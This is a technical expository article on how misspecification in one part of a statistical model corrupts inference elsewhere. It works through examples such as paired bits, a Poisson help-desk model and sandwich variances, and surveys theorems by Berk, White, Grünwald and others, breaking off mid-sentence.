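# How misspecification in one part of an environment corrupts learning about the rest

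## What it means for a model to be wrong in one part

A statistical learner's model is misspecified when its candidate explanations do not include the process that produces the data. Almost every model in practical use is misspecified to some degree because its builders simplify, and they often know roughly which part they simplified. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) note in *Better together?* that pharmacologists, for instance, generally trust their equations for what the body does to a drug more than those for what the drug does to the body.

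Sometimes a learner whose model is wrong in one part gets only that part wrong. But a learner that fits one model to everything it observes can also fail to learn a regularity that the model describes correctly, because the model is wrong about something else in the same data.

### The learner and its score

A model, or hypothesis class, is a set of probability distributions. Each distribution is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible set of data. Parameters are the numbers that distinguish the hypotheses. For example, the model "a coin of unknown bias" has one parameter, the bias, and one distribution for each value between 0 and 1. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood, the simplest way to learn, picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood.

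A Bayesian learner keeps all the hypotheses and gives each a weight. The weights before the data are the prior, and the weights afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

posterior of h = (prior of h × likelihood of h) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

To forecast, the learner averages the forecasts of its hypotheses, using the posterior as weights.

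The likelihood of a long data set is a tiny product of many probabilities, so logarithms are easier to work with. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, log loss is measured in bits. An outcome forecast at 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, one forecast at 0.99 gives about 0.01, and one forecast at 0.01 gives 6.64. Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, explains that a code built on the forecast needs about as many binary digits to record the outcome as the log loss in bits. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when another is true. It is zero only when the two distributions agree.

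In these terms Bayes' rule for two hypotheses A and B becomes a sum:

log of the posterior odds on B = log of the prior odds on B + (total log loss of A − total log loss of B)

Each total covers all the data. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, note that the same is true when a statistician compares whole models, because the log probability a model gives to a data set is the sum of the log probabilities it gave to each observation in turn. They also note that this sum can be read as a running prediction score even if no member of the model is true. In both cases, each candidate gets a single score under Bayes' rule, with no separate score for the part of the data someone cares about.

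### Two bits, one rule

Suppose bits arrive in pairs. The first bit of each pair is a fair coin toss, and the second always copies the first. A learner starts with two hypotheses and equal prior weights. Under hypothesis A, the second bit copies the first with probability 0.99, which is nearly right, and the first bit is 1 with probability 0.99, which is badly wrong. Under hypothesis B, both bits are independent fair coin tosses, so B is right about the first bit but omits the copying.

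On the second bit, A's loss is 0.01 bits per pair and B's is 1 bit. On the first bit, B's loss is again 1 bit, while A's is almost zero when the coin shows 1 and 6.64 bits when it shows 0, for an average of 3.33. The table adds a third hypothesis, C, which the learner does not yet have. Under C, the second bit copies the first with probability 0.99, and the first bit is fair.

| Average log loss per pair, in bits | First bit | Second bit | Total |
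|---|---|---|---|
| A: copying, first bit nearly always 1 | 3.33 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| B: two fair coins | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| C: copying, fair first bit | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

B therefore gains an average of about 1.34 bits on A per pair. When two wrong distributions compete, the one with the lower expected log loss leads by a margin that grows in proportion to the amount of data. Grünwald shows this with an example in which Mr. A and Mrs. B each encode a sample using a different wrong code. After 100 pairs, B's lead here is about 134 bits, or odds of roughly 10^40 to 1. A could be ahead only if fewer than 30 of the 100 tosses had come up 0, which happens with a fair coin about once in 60,000 runs.

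After seeing the second bit copy the first in all 100 pairs, the learner still forecasts the second bit at even odds, and more pairs only make it more confident in B. Its model does contain the copying rule, as part of A, and A predicts the second bits better than B by almost one bit of log score per pair. But A is scored on both bits together, and its claim about the first bit loses more than the copying rule gains.

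If the learner also has C, then C gains 0.99 bits on B with every pair, whichever way the coin falls, and the learner soon forecasts copying at 99%. Even if C starts with a millionth of B's prior weight, it catches up in 21 pairs. The enlarged model is still misspecified, strictly speaking, because the copying never fails and no hypothesis assigns it probability 1. This remaining error adds about 0.015 bits of loss per pair and does negligible harm.

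A less obvious repair leaves the first bit as badly modelled as before. It replaces B and C with a hypothesis D, on which the first bit is 1 with probability 0.99 and the second is a fair coin. A and D make the same mistake about the first bit and incur the same 3.33-bit loss on it, so the loss cancels when Bayes' rule compares them. A predicts the second bit better, so the learner discovers the copying. The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it will spread. In the original pair of hypotheses, the damage arose because the error about the first bit was paired with the truth about the second.

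### A bad prior is a different fault

A learner can also do badly because it gave the right hypothesis too little weight at the start, but that is a much milder problem. For a finite or countable model, Grünwald derives that if a hypothesis has prior weight W, the Bayesian forecast's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's own by at most −log W, however long the data run. For a weight of one in a million, the total excess is at most 20 bits. In the paired-bits example, by contrast, a learner with no hypothesis like C loses about one extra bit on every pair, indefinitely. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) draws the same contrast for models with finitely many parameters, where the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows but more data generally does not relieve misspecification.

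The two faults coincide when the prior gives the true hypothesis exactly zero weight, and terminology for this case varies. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on learning theory, says a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true hypothesis any positive weight, however small, and calls it a "misspecified prior" if it gives none. It is simpler to treat a hypothesis with zero weight as outside the model and to use "misspecified" only for models.

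The essay's examples show how much misspecified cases can differ. The learner assumes independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. If the data do come from such a coin, its forecast converges to the true bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast the model can give. If the outcomes come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the forecast never settles. At the end of each long run, the learner assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome whose run has just ended.

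Misspecification also differs from overfitting, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, fits a straight line to points on a curve. The line is wrong even with plenty of data, and its position depends on which part of the curve the data cover. With enough data, a misspecified learner typically converges to the pseudo-true parameter, the one whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) point out in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* that this is often not the quantity an economist wants.

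### How an error spreads

The paired bits illustrate bundling, one way that an error in one part of a model can corrupt learning about the rest. Each hypothesis combines assumptions about several parts of the data, the learner can only accept or reject them together, and no hypothesis has the right combination. Bundling can be hard to notice when it is introduced for technical convenience. Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, study learners that choose among classifiers, rules that sort inputs into two classes. A classifier on its own assigns no probabilities, so Bayes' rule cannot score it. The standard fix is to give each classifier an error rate and assume that the rate is the same for every input. Each hypothesis then includes an assumption about where mistakes fall, even if only the choice of classifier is of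 interest.

Bundling also causes a problem described in the essay *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*. A learner faces a sequence that none of its hypotheses describes, although every fourth bit is always the same. The standard theory does not guarantee that the learner will predict even those bits correctly. This question belongs to the study of "selected bits", which are bits fixed by a rule in an otherwise unmanageable sequence. The essay presents this as a missing guarantee and does not suggest that real learners usually fail this way.

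Errors also travel through shared parameters. Jacob and colleagues set out the simplest case, a model made of two modules, each with its own data. The first module has a parameter θ₁ and data Y₁. The second has data Y₂ and a parameter θ₂ of its own, but it needs θ₁ as well. The posterior for θ₁ given everything is then proportional to a product:

(posterior for θ₁ from Y₁ alone) × (probability of Y₂ given θ₁)

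They call the second factor feedback. If both modules are right, feedback is extra information about θ₁ and the learner should use it. If the second module is wrong, feedback pulls θ₁ towards whatever value best compensates for the error. Suppose a model takes two scales to be accurate and equally noisy, but one of them reads a gram heavy. The good scale gives ten readings of a weight, averaging 100 grams, and the heavy one gives a thousand, averaging 101. With no prior preference, the joint estimate is the average of all the readings, 100.99 grams, which is almost a gram too high because the biased readings far outnumber the good ones.

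This can happen even in a model that was not built from modules. Steinhardt describes an analyst who infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy, using a model that leaves out the weather. If a recorded trait is correlated with hot days, the model may attribute a liking for cold drinks to that trait. But an error in one part does not always spread to the others, even when they share a likelihood. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, considers a model with a wrong assumption about how individuals vary. This assumption is a nuisance component, which the analyst needs to write down the model but has no other interest in. Whether the error distorts the estimate of the effect of interest depends on how that effect enters the model and on which averages or symmetries the wrong assumption leaves intact.

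The remaining route, through mixtures, is the least intuitive. A Bayesian learner forecasts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, and an average of wrong distributions can be closer to the truth than any one of them. For example, suppose a model has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each hypothesis has an expected log loss of 1.32 bits per toss. An even mixture of the two has a loss of exactly 1 bit, the same as the true distribution.

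Bayes' rule does not necessarily find such a mixture or stay with it. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) find that, with these two coins, the posterior tends to shift heavily toward one of them. After 10,000 tosses, there is a chance of at least 0.32 that one coin's weight has fallen to about 2^−50 or less, even though the two are equally bad. For the paired bits, a forecast for each pair with 35% of the weight on A and 65% on B would have a loss of about 1.79 bits, less than B's 2, but the learner's weight still concentrates on B.

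In a model with many hypotheses, the posterior can stay spread out for much longer. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" when there is a real chance that, over a range of sample sizes, the averaged forecast differs substantially from every single distribution in the model, and "benign" otherwise. The existence of a better mixture makes bad misspecification possible but does not guarantee it. Under bad misspecification, the averaged forecast may reach a lower total log loss than the best single distribution in the model, which they call hypercompression. This is an advantage if only log loss matters, but the low loss is misleading for other purposes. In the regressions they study, which predict one quantity from others, any single hypothesis with nearly the lowest log loss also predicts the average outcome well, but a mixture can match or beat that log loss and still predict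 the average badly. Their model contained the right curve and was wrong only about the noise around it, yet the learner still drifted away from the curve.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem that a learner converges rules out failure for every data source that meets its conditions. But Grünwald and van Ommen observe that the strongest such theorems for misspecified models need much stronger conditions than their counterparts for correct models, and their own regression example behaves badly even though it looks ordinary. Proving that a learner can fail takes only one data source. Grünwald and Langford construct a problem in which the Bayesian classifier's error rate stays above the best available rate at every large sample size. No simulation could establish this, because every simulation stops at some finite sample size. But a problem built to allow a proof may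 not resemble any that scientists meet in practice, and the proof doesn't show how common such problems are.

Simulations allow more realistic settings but can't establish long-run behaviour with certainty. The experimenter knows the truth and can change one ingredient at a time, and so can trace a failure to a particular error. Grünwald and van Ommen moved from classification to regression because regression is closer to ordinary practice, but they found it too hard to analyse and so "only demonstrate the inconsistency empirically". They add that further study is needed to learn whether similar things happen with real data.

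In scientific data analysis nobody knows the truth, so the usual evidence of misspecification is an estimate that moves when the analyst disconnects a suspect part of the model, or one that conflicts with an outside measurement. Either may have more than one explanation. In experiments with neural networks, researchers control the data, but the networks have no explicit list of hypotheses with prior weights. A network that fails to learn a rule therefore shows that the failure occurs in such systems, but not which route led to it. People are even harder to study, because an experimenter can plant or measure a false belief but has to infer the person's other beliefs from their choices.

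## Theorems on where a learner with a wrong model ends up

Several theorems, each with different conditions, show that a misspecified learner converges to the pseudo-true parameter. The simplest can be proved in a few lines.

### Why the closest distribution wins

Suppose the observations x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from one distribution g, and the model has a distribution f_θ for each value of a parameter θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average log likelihood:

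Lₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [log f_θ(x₁) + … + log f_θ(xₙ)]

For any fixed θ this is an average of n independent quantities, so by the law of large numbers it approaches its expectation under g, λ(θ) = E[log f_θ(x)]. The KL divergence of f_θ from the truth is

KL(g, f_θ) = E[log g(x)] − λ(θ)

The first term does not involve θ, so the θ that maximizes λ also minimizes the KL divergence. This θ is the pseudo-true parameter, θ*.

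The law of large numbers applies to one θ at a time, but the learner chooses the highest point of Lₙ over all θ, and stray peaks could keep appearing at new values of θ. The maximum likelihood estimate still converges to θ* if θ ranges over a closed and bounded set, log f_θ(x) is continuous in θ, its absolute value is bounded by the same function of x for every θ, that function has a finite expectation, and λ has a single highest point.

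White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber, who worked independently, as the first to ask where estimates from a wrong model end up. Berk studied the Bayesian case. Huber, in 1967, gave very general conditions under which maximum likelihood estimates converge to a well-defined limit. White brought the results together for econometricians and warned that the limit may not be the correct value of a parameter of interest.

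### Right about one thing, wrong about another

Take a learner that models the number of calls a help desk receives each hour. It uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts whose one parameter θ is both the mean and the variance. The calls actually have a mean of 9 and a variance of 36, perhaps because they come in bursts. The Poisson log likelihood of a count x is x log θ − θ, plus a term without θ, so

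λ(θ) = 9 log θ − θ + constant

The slope of this curve is 9/θ − 1, which is zero at θ = 9. The learner therefore finds the correct mean, despite being wrong about the variance.

It does much worse on quiet hours. A Poisson distribution with mean 9 gives an hour without calls a probability of about 1 in 8,100. If the true counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for bursty counts, their mean and variance imply a probability of 1 in 64. More data will not correct this forecast, because θ = 9 is already the model's best overall fit.

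The closest distribution can also be wrong about everything the learner cares about. In the paired bits, where the first bit is a fair toss and the second always copies it, suppose a single parameter q does two jobs: the first bit is 1 with probability q, and the second copies the first with probability q. The expected log likelihood per pair is

½ log q + ½ log(1 − q) + log q

which is highest at q = 3/4. The learner ends up forecasting the copying at 75%, although its model contains values of q that put copying as close to certainty as one likes, and it also thinks the fair coin is biased. If a third bit copied the first as well, again with probability q under the model, the answer would move to 5/6. The pseudo-true value is a compromise, and its position depends on how much data of each kind the learner has to fit.

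Steinhardt's straight line through points on a curve is the same kind of compromise, and Andreas Buja and colleagues conclude that the slopes of such lines need to be reinterpreted. If the truth is y = x², the best line has slope 1 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Two analysts who sampled inputs from these different ranges could report very different slopes for the same relationship without either making an estimation error.

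### What happens to the posterior

Similar reasoning applies to a Bayesian learner. As with the paired bits, if one hypothesis has a steadily higher average log likelihood than another, the ratio of their posterior weights grows exponentially, so the hypotheses closest to the truth end up with nearly all the weight.

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of parameter values that he called the asymptotic carrier. The model, the support of the prior and the true distribution determine this set. It may contain several points, in which case the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them.

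This can happen when the real coin is fair but the learner considers only the two coins from the previous section, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. Each head moves the log odds 2 bits towards the 80% coin, and each tail moves them 2 bits towards the 20% coin. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, which makes ever larger excursions from zero but always returns eventually. As a result, the learner keeps switching forever between being nearly certain of one coin and nearly certain of the other.

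In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen (2018) discusses an agent that compares two models of a coin, "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails", and spreads its prior evenly over all the biases in each. The coin is again fair. Autzen reports Yang's result that the posterior probability of the heads model does not approach 1/2. In very large samples it behaves like a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it has a 10% chance of exceeding 0.9. The agent's posterior for the bias itself does concentrate on 1/2, which shows that the coin is practically fair, but someone who reads only the model probabilities may see strong support for a bias that does not exist.

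When there is a single closest point, the posterior can converge to it even though the model is wrong. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for this convergence and showed that exponential models, including the Poisson, meet them under mild assumptions.

### Why the posterior has the wrong width

Even when the learner settles on the right target, it can misjudge how close it is. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, a set of course notes, derives the actual error of the maximum likelihood estimate. Write θ̂ for the estimate and l(θ) for the total log likelihood. The slope of l is zero at θ̂. Approximating that slope by a straight line around θ* gives

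0 ≈ l′(θ*) + l″(θ*) × (θ̂ − θ*)

and so

√n × (θ̂ − θ*) ≈ [l′(θ*)/√n] ÷ [−l″(θ*)/n]

The numerator is a scaled sum of n independent slopes, one per observation, each with expectation zero. By the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, and its variance V is the variance of a single slope. The denominator approaches H, the expected curvature of the log likelihood per observation. For large n, the estimate is therefore roughly normal around θ*, with variance

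H⁻¹VH⁻¹ ÷ n

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because V sits between two copies of H⁻¹. (With several parameters, H and V are matrices.) If the model is correct, V equals H and the expression simplifies to H⁻¹ ÷ n. V and H generally differ when the model is wrong.

The posterior's width depends only on H, not on how much the slopes actually vary from one observation to the next. Near its peak, the log likelihood looks like a downward parabola with curvature nH, and exponentiating it gives a normal distribution with variance H⁻¹ ÷ n. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the whole posterior approaches this normal shape, centred on the maximum likelihood estimate.

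For the help desk, the slope from one hour is x/9 − 1 at θ* = 9, so V = 36/81 = 4/9, and the curvature is H = 1/9. The table shows the results after 100 hours.

| After 100 hours | Poisson posterior | Actual sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9/100 | 36/100 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The learner's intervals are half as wide as they should be, so its "95%" intervals contain the true mean only about 67% of the time. More data doesn't fix this, because the learner's intervals and the correct ones shrink at the same rate.

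A model that assumes the wrong variance can produce intervals that are too narrow or too wide. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes normal data with variance 1 when the real variance is σ². If σ is 10, a 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only about 16% of the time. If σ is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as necessary. Coverage approaches 0 as σ grows and 1 as σ shrinks toward 0.

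White used the difference between V and H to check for misspecification. An analyst can estimate both from the data, and a large discrepancy is a sign that the model is wrong. In the help desk example, V is four times H, which an analyst would soon notice. A match is weaker evidence that the model is right, because in the normal example V equals H whenever the true variance is 1, however far from normal the data are in other ways.

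### Correcting the width leaves the target alone

In *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, Müller (2013) proposes replacing the posterior with an artificial normal posterior centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich variance. He shows that in large samples this generally lowers the risk (expected loss over repeated samples) of inferences about the pseudo-true parameter. For the help desk, the replacement doubles the posterior's standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.6. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/4 would have the same effect here, but Jewson notes that with several parameters no single power can, in general, correct every variance.

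These corrections widen or narrow the posterior around the same θ*. They would give the learner with the shared parameter q a better-calibrated interval around 3/4, but the learner would still forecast the copying badly. David Freedman makes this objection in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012). He argues that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, and if it is badly wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance of an estimate that no longer means much. The help desk fits neither case, because its model is badly wrong about the variance but θ is still the mean number of calls. The value of the correction therefore depends on what θ* represents in the application.

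### Stricter conditions than for a correct model

For models with finitely many parameters, the extra conditions are modest. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) assume that the prior density is continuous and positive near θ*, that the log likelihood is approximately quadratic there, and that the posterior concentrates around θ* at the usual rate, within a distance of order 1/√n. For independent data, they ensure the quadratic approximation by bounding how fast the log likelihood can change with θ, a slightly stronger condition than a correct model would require. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) reaches a similar result without specifying the rate in advance. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the technical smoothness assumptions on the log likelihood when the log likelihood (such as the Poisson's)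 and the log prior are both concave in the parameter.

The difference is larger for models that no finite list of parameters can describe, such as the set of all smooth curves. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, study how fast the posterior closes in on the closest distribution, P*. They show that the weight on hypotheses further from P* than a constant times εₙ tends to zero, where εₙ is a distance that shrinks as n grows. One condition, which carries over directly from the theory of correct models, is that the prior puts weight of at least exp(−Lnεₙ²), for some constant L, on hypotheses whose log loss is very close to that of P*.

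Their other main condition limits the model's complexity, and here misspecification makes a real difference. The proof groups the hypotheses away from P* into a limited number of sets, and the data must be able to tell every distribution in each set from P*. The sets are convex, so they include mixtures of the hypotheses in them, even mixtures that do not belong to the model. Writing p and p* for the probabilities that a distribution P in such a set and P* give to an observation, the condition requires a power α between 0 and 1 for which

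−log E[(p/p*)^α] ≥ ε²/4

where ε measures the distance from P*. If a mixture in the set has a lower expected log loss than P*, the expectation exceeds 1 for every α, the left side is negative and the condition fails. A correct model cannot run into this problem, because P* is then the truth and nothing is closer to the truth than itself. The ability of mixtures to outperform every single hypothesis is therefore an obstacle to the proof as well as a curiosity about forecasting. It does not follow that the posterior goes astray whenever the condition fails, since the condition is sufficient for convergence and may not be necessary.

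Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, avoids this kind of test. His theorems give convergence rates for observations that depend on one another, and they apply even when the model contains no closest hypothesis, only hypotheses that come ever closer to a limit. They require their own conditions on the prior and on the behaviour of the likelihood. Mildner also gives an explicit counterexample to Cosma Shalizi's 2009 theorem on convergence rates, which had been one of the main results for dependent data.

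### What a posterior means when no hypothesis is true

A posterior probability is normally the probability that a hypothesis is true. If the learner knows that all its hypotheses are false, this reading makes no sense, and convergence theorems do not supply another. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer one that treats Bayes' rule as the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all ways q of distributing weight over the hypotheses, the posterior is the one that minimises

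(average total log loss of the hypotheses, weighted by q) + KL(q, prior)

The first term rewards fit to the data and the second penalises departure from the prior. Substituting Bayes' rule turns the expression into KL(q, posterior) plus a term that does not depend on q. That divergence is zero only when q is the posterior, so the posterior is the solution. This holds even if no hypothesis is true, so the posterior remains sensible for anyone who accepts this trade-off as a measure of good beliefs. Jewson explains that the KL penalty makes the result the same whether the learner processes the data in one batch or several.

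The formula also helps explain why Bayes' rule can miss a good mixture. It uses the average of the separate hypotheses' losses, not the loss of their averaged forecast. With the 20% and 80% coins, every choice of q has the same expected loss under this formula, even though the even mixture gives a better forecast.

Bissiri and colleagues then let the learner replace log loss with another loss, chosen for the quantity of interest. In the example with the shared parameter q, the learner could count only the log loss on the second bit, given the first. With an even prior on q, it would forecast copying at about 99% after 100 pairs instead of settling at 75%. To choose the loss, the learner must know in advance which part of the data matters. If the loss does not come from a probability model, its scale is also undetermined. Jewson points out that doubling such a loss keeps the same target but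 makes the posterior more concentrated, so the analyst has to calibrate the width separately.

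## Theorems on when an error stays in its own part of the model

When the pseudo-true parameter has several components, some can be right while others are wrong. Whether the component of interest is right depends on how it enters the likelihood.

### Separate parameters

Suppose the data have two parts, y₁ and y₂. The model describes y₁ with a parameter α, and y₂ given y₁ with a parameter β. If α and β can vary freely and the prior makes them independent, then

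log p(y₁, y₂ | α, β) = log p(y₁ | α) + log p(y₂ | y₁, β)

posterior(α, β) ∝ [prior(α) × p(y₁ | α)] × [prior(β) × p(y₂ | y₁, β)]

The posterior for β is proportional to the second bracket alone, so the learner reaches the same conclusions about β however badly the model describes y₁. This holds at every sample size, and also for maximum likelihood, because each term can be maximized separately.

In the paired-bits example, hypotheses A, B, C and D are the four combinations of two assumptions about the first bit and two about the second. A learner that gives all four equal weight has an independent prior. Each pair in which the second bit copies the first multiplies the learner's odds on copying by 1.98 (0.99 ÷ 0.5), whatever the first bit is. If the learner considers only A and B, the assumption about the first bit determines the assumption about the second, so the prior is not independent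 and the argument fails. Bundling is therefore an extreme form of prior dependence. It gives the missing combinations zero weight, and data cannot change that. If those combinations had even a little weight, the dependence would only delay learning.

Statisticians call this kind of split a parameter cut, which is different from the cut posteriors that analysts use to protect a trusted module. Battey and Reid (2024) note in *On the role of parametrization in models with a misspecified nuisance component* that relatively few models have a parameter cut. Their examples include a causal model by Evans and Didelez, in which one set of parameters describes how people come to receive a treatment and another describes its effects. An analyst can get the first set wrong and still estimate the effects consistently, meaning that the estimates converge to the true values as the data grow.

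### A hidden variable joins the parts again

The split also requires the learner to observe y₁. If y₁ is hidden, the probability of the remaining data is a sum over its possible values:

p(y₂ | α, β) = Σ p(y₁ | α) × p(y₂ | y₁, β)

The logarithm of a sum does not separate into a term for α and a term for β, so an error about one can now affect the other.

Cozman and Cohen (2006), in a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, give a fictitious example in which a classifier predicts a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. The baby's sex affects craving, and craving affects weight gain. The classifier uses naive Bayes, which wrongly assumes that the two clues are independent once the sex is known. It already has the correct craving probabilities for each sex and must learn the proportion of boys and the probability of low weight gain for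 each sex.

| | Sex recorded | Sex almost always hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of low gain, girls | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Estimated probability of low gain, boys | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Classification errors | 15% | 22% |

When the records are labelled with the baby's sex, the likelihood splits into separate factors and each estimate is a simple frequency. The estimates in the first column are correct, and no classifier could make fewer errors than one that uses them, even though the model is wrong about how the clues are related. As unlabelled records come to outnumber labelled ones, the estimates shift to the values in the second column.

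The cause is the missing link between craving and weight gain. With the correct frequencies, the model accounts for only about half of their covariance. A learner that cannot see the babies' sex makes up the shortfall by exaggerating how much weight gain differs between boys and girls. The estimates in the second column reproduce the joint frequencies of craving and weight gain exactly, so the error cannot be detected from the unlabelled records.

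### One parameter for two sources of data

Errors can also spread when every variable is visible, if two parts of the model share a parameter. Take 100 trusted observations that average 0 and 900 doubtful ones that average 1. The learner assumes that all 1,000 have the same mean μ and a variance of 1, and it starts with a flat prior. Its posterior for μ is normal, with

mean = (100 × 0 + 900 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.9

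standard deviation = 1 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.03

If the trusted observations are sound and μ is really 0, the posterior mean is about 28 standard deviations from the truth. The trusted observations alone would have given an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding the doubtful data makes the learner wrong and more confident. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only narrow the posterior around 0.9.

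If the doubtful module has parameters of its own, the error can distort their estimates too, because the learner computes them using a compromise value of the shared parameter. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) describes this for two modules with a shared parameter, where an error in either module contaminates inferences about both.

Pooling still helps if the doubtful source is only slightly biased. If its bias is b, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of (0.9b)² + 1/1,000, compared with 1/100 for the trusted observations alone. Pooling is better when b is below about 0.105, which is also the standard error of the difference between the two group averages. A bias small enough for pooling to help is therefore too small to detect reliably. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) finds the same difficulty more generally.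 When the second module is only mildly wrong, the full posterior is narrower and in nearly the same place, so it is unclear whether discarding the doubtful information helps.

An analyst who knows which source is doubtful can model its observations as having mean μ + b and estimate both μ and b. With a flat prior on b, the doubtful observations no longer affect the posterior for μ. With a normal prior on b that has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, μ has a posterior mean of 0.04 and a posterior standard deviation just under 0.1. Allowing for a moderate bias removes nearly all the damage, but in this example it also loses nearly all the information the doubtful observations could have added.

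### Means that survive a wrong distribution

Sharing a parameter does not always do harm. The help desk's Poisson model uses θ for both the mean and the variance, yet it finds the correct mean. Christian Gourieroux, Alain Monfort and Alain Trognon explained why in 1984. They considered linear exponential families, whose distributions have the form

f(x | m) = exp[A(m) + B(x) + C(m) × x]

where m is the mean. The Poisson family is one, and so is the normal family with a fixed variance. The slope of the log likelihood in m is A′(m) + C′(m)x. Its expectation must be zero when the model is right, so A′(m) = −C′(m)m and the slope becomes

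C′(m) × (x − m)

For data from any distribution with mean μ, the expected slope is C′(m)(μ − m), which is zero at m = μ. The same argument covers a mean that varies with other measurements, if the model contains the correct formula for the mean and the data vary enough to determine the formula's parameters. Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon also proved a converse, that only linear exponential families guarantee the right mean regardless of the rest of the true distribution.

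The help desk shows how much the choice of family matters. Suppose the analyst replaces the Poisson distribution with a normal distribution whose variance equals its mean m. Both models tie the variance to the mean in the same way, but the normal log likelihood contains −x²/(2m), so it is not linear in x. Its expected slope is zero when

m² + m = E[x²] = 36 + 81 = 117

which gives m ≈ 10.3, not the true mean of 9. The learner raises its estimate of the mean because that is the only way it can account for the extra variance.

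Other families estimate a different feature of the data. With a Laplace distribution, the maximum likelihood estimate of the centre is the median. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, the Laplace estimate converges to the median, about 6.9 minutes. In a regression, though, a Laplace model can still find the correct slope if the noise has the same distribution at every input, because the mean and median then differ by a constant, which affects only the intercept. *Consistent Pseudo-Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault, 2017) surveys results of this kind and emphasizes that stronger assumptions about the noise allow more of the wrong distributions to give consistent estimates.

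Regression with normal noise is the most familiar case. The usual model assumes that the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere. Grünwald and van Ommen write the expected log loss, in natural logarithms, as

(expected squared error of the curve) ÷ 2σ² + ½ log(2πσ²)

For any fixed σ², the curve with the lowest log loss is the one with the lowest squared error. So if the model contains the true regression curve, which gives the average outcome at each input, that curve fits best, however unevenly the noise is spread. Minimizing over σ² then sets it equal to the curve's expected squared error. In their main example, half of the points have noise of variance σ₀² and the other half have none, so the best-fitting distribution has the correct curve but a variance of σ₀²/2 everywhere, which matches the average noise variance but is wrong at every input.

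This is the best distribution in the model, but a Bayesian learner can still drift away from it, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations.

### A condition for any parameter of interest

Battey and Reid generalize the question beyond means. Write ψ for the parameter of interest, λ for the nuisance parameter and ℓ(ψ, λ) for the model's log likelihood. The model is wrong for every value of λ, but ψ has the same meaning in the model as in reality, where its true value is ψ*. As the data grow, the maximum likelihood estimates settle at some (ψ⁰, λ⁰). If ℓ is strictly concave in ψ and λ together, then Battey and Reid prove that ψ⁰ = ψ* if and only if

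E[∂ℓ/∂ψ] = 0 at (ψ*, λ⁰)

where the expectation is over the true distribution of the data. In other words, once the nuisance parameter has reached its limit, the likelihood must have no average slope in ψ at the true value.

Analysts usually cannot check this directly, because λ⁰ depends on the unknown truth. They can sometimes show instead that the average slope at ψ* is zero for every λ. For that to hold, ψ* must be orthogonal to the nuisance parameter:

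E[∂²ℓ/∂ψ∂λ] = 0 at ψ*, for every λ

Orthogonality means that changing λ does not, on average, change the slope in ψ. A parameter cut is the special case where changing λ leaves the slope unchanged for every data set. Orthogonality alone does not make the average slope zero, because the slope could average the same non-zero number at every λ. But if the average slope is zero at one λ, orthogonality makes it zero at all of them. In the regression above, the slope at the true curve is a sum of noise terms divided by σ², so it averages zero for every σ².

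Battey and Reid also give a weaker sufficient condition. When ψ and λ are single numbers, it is

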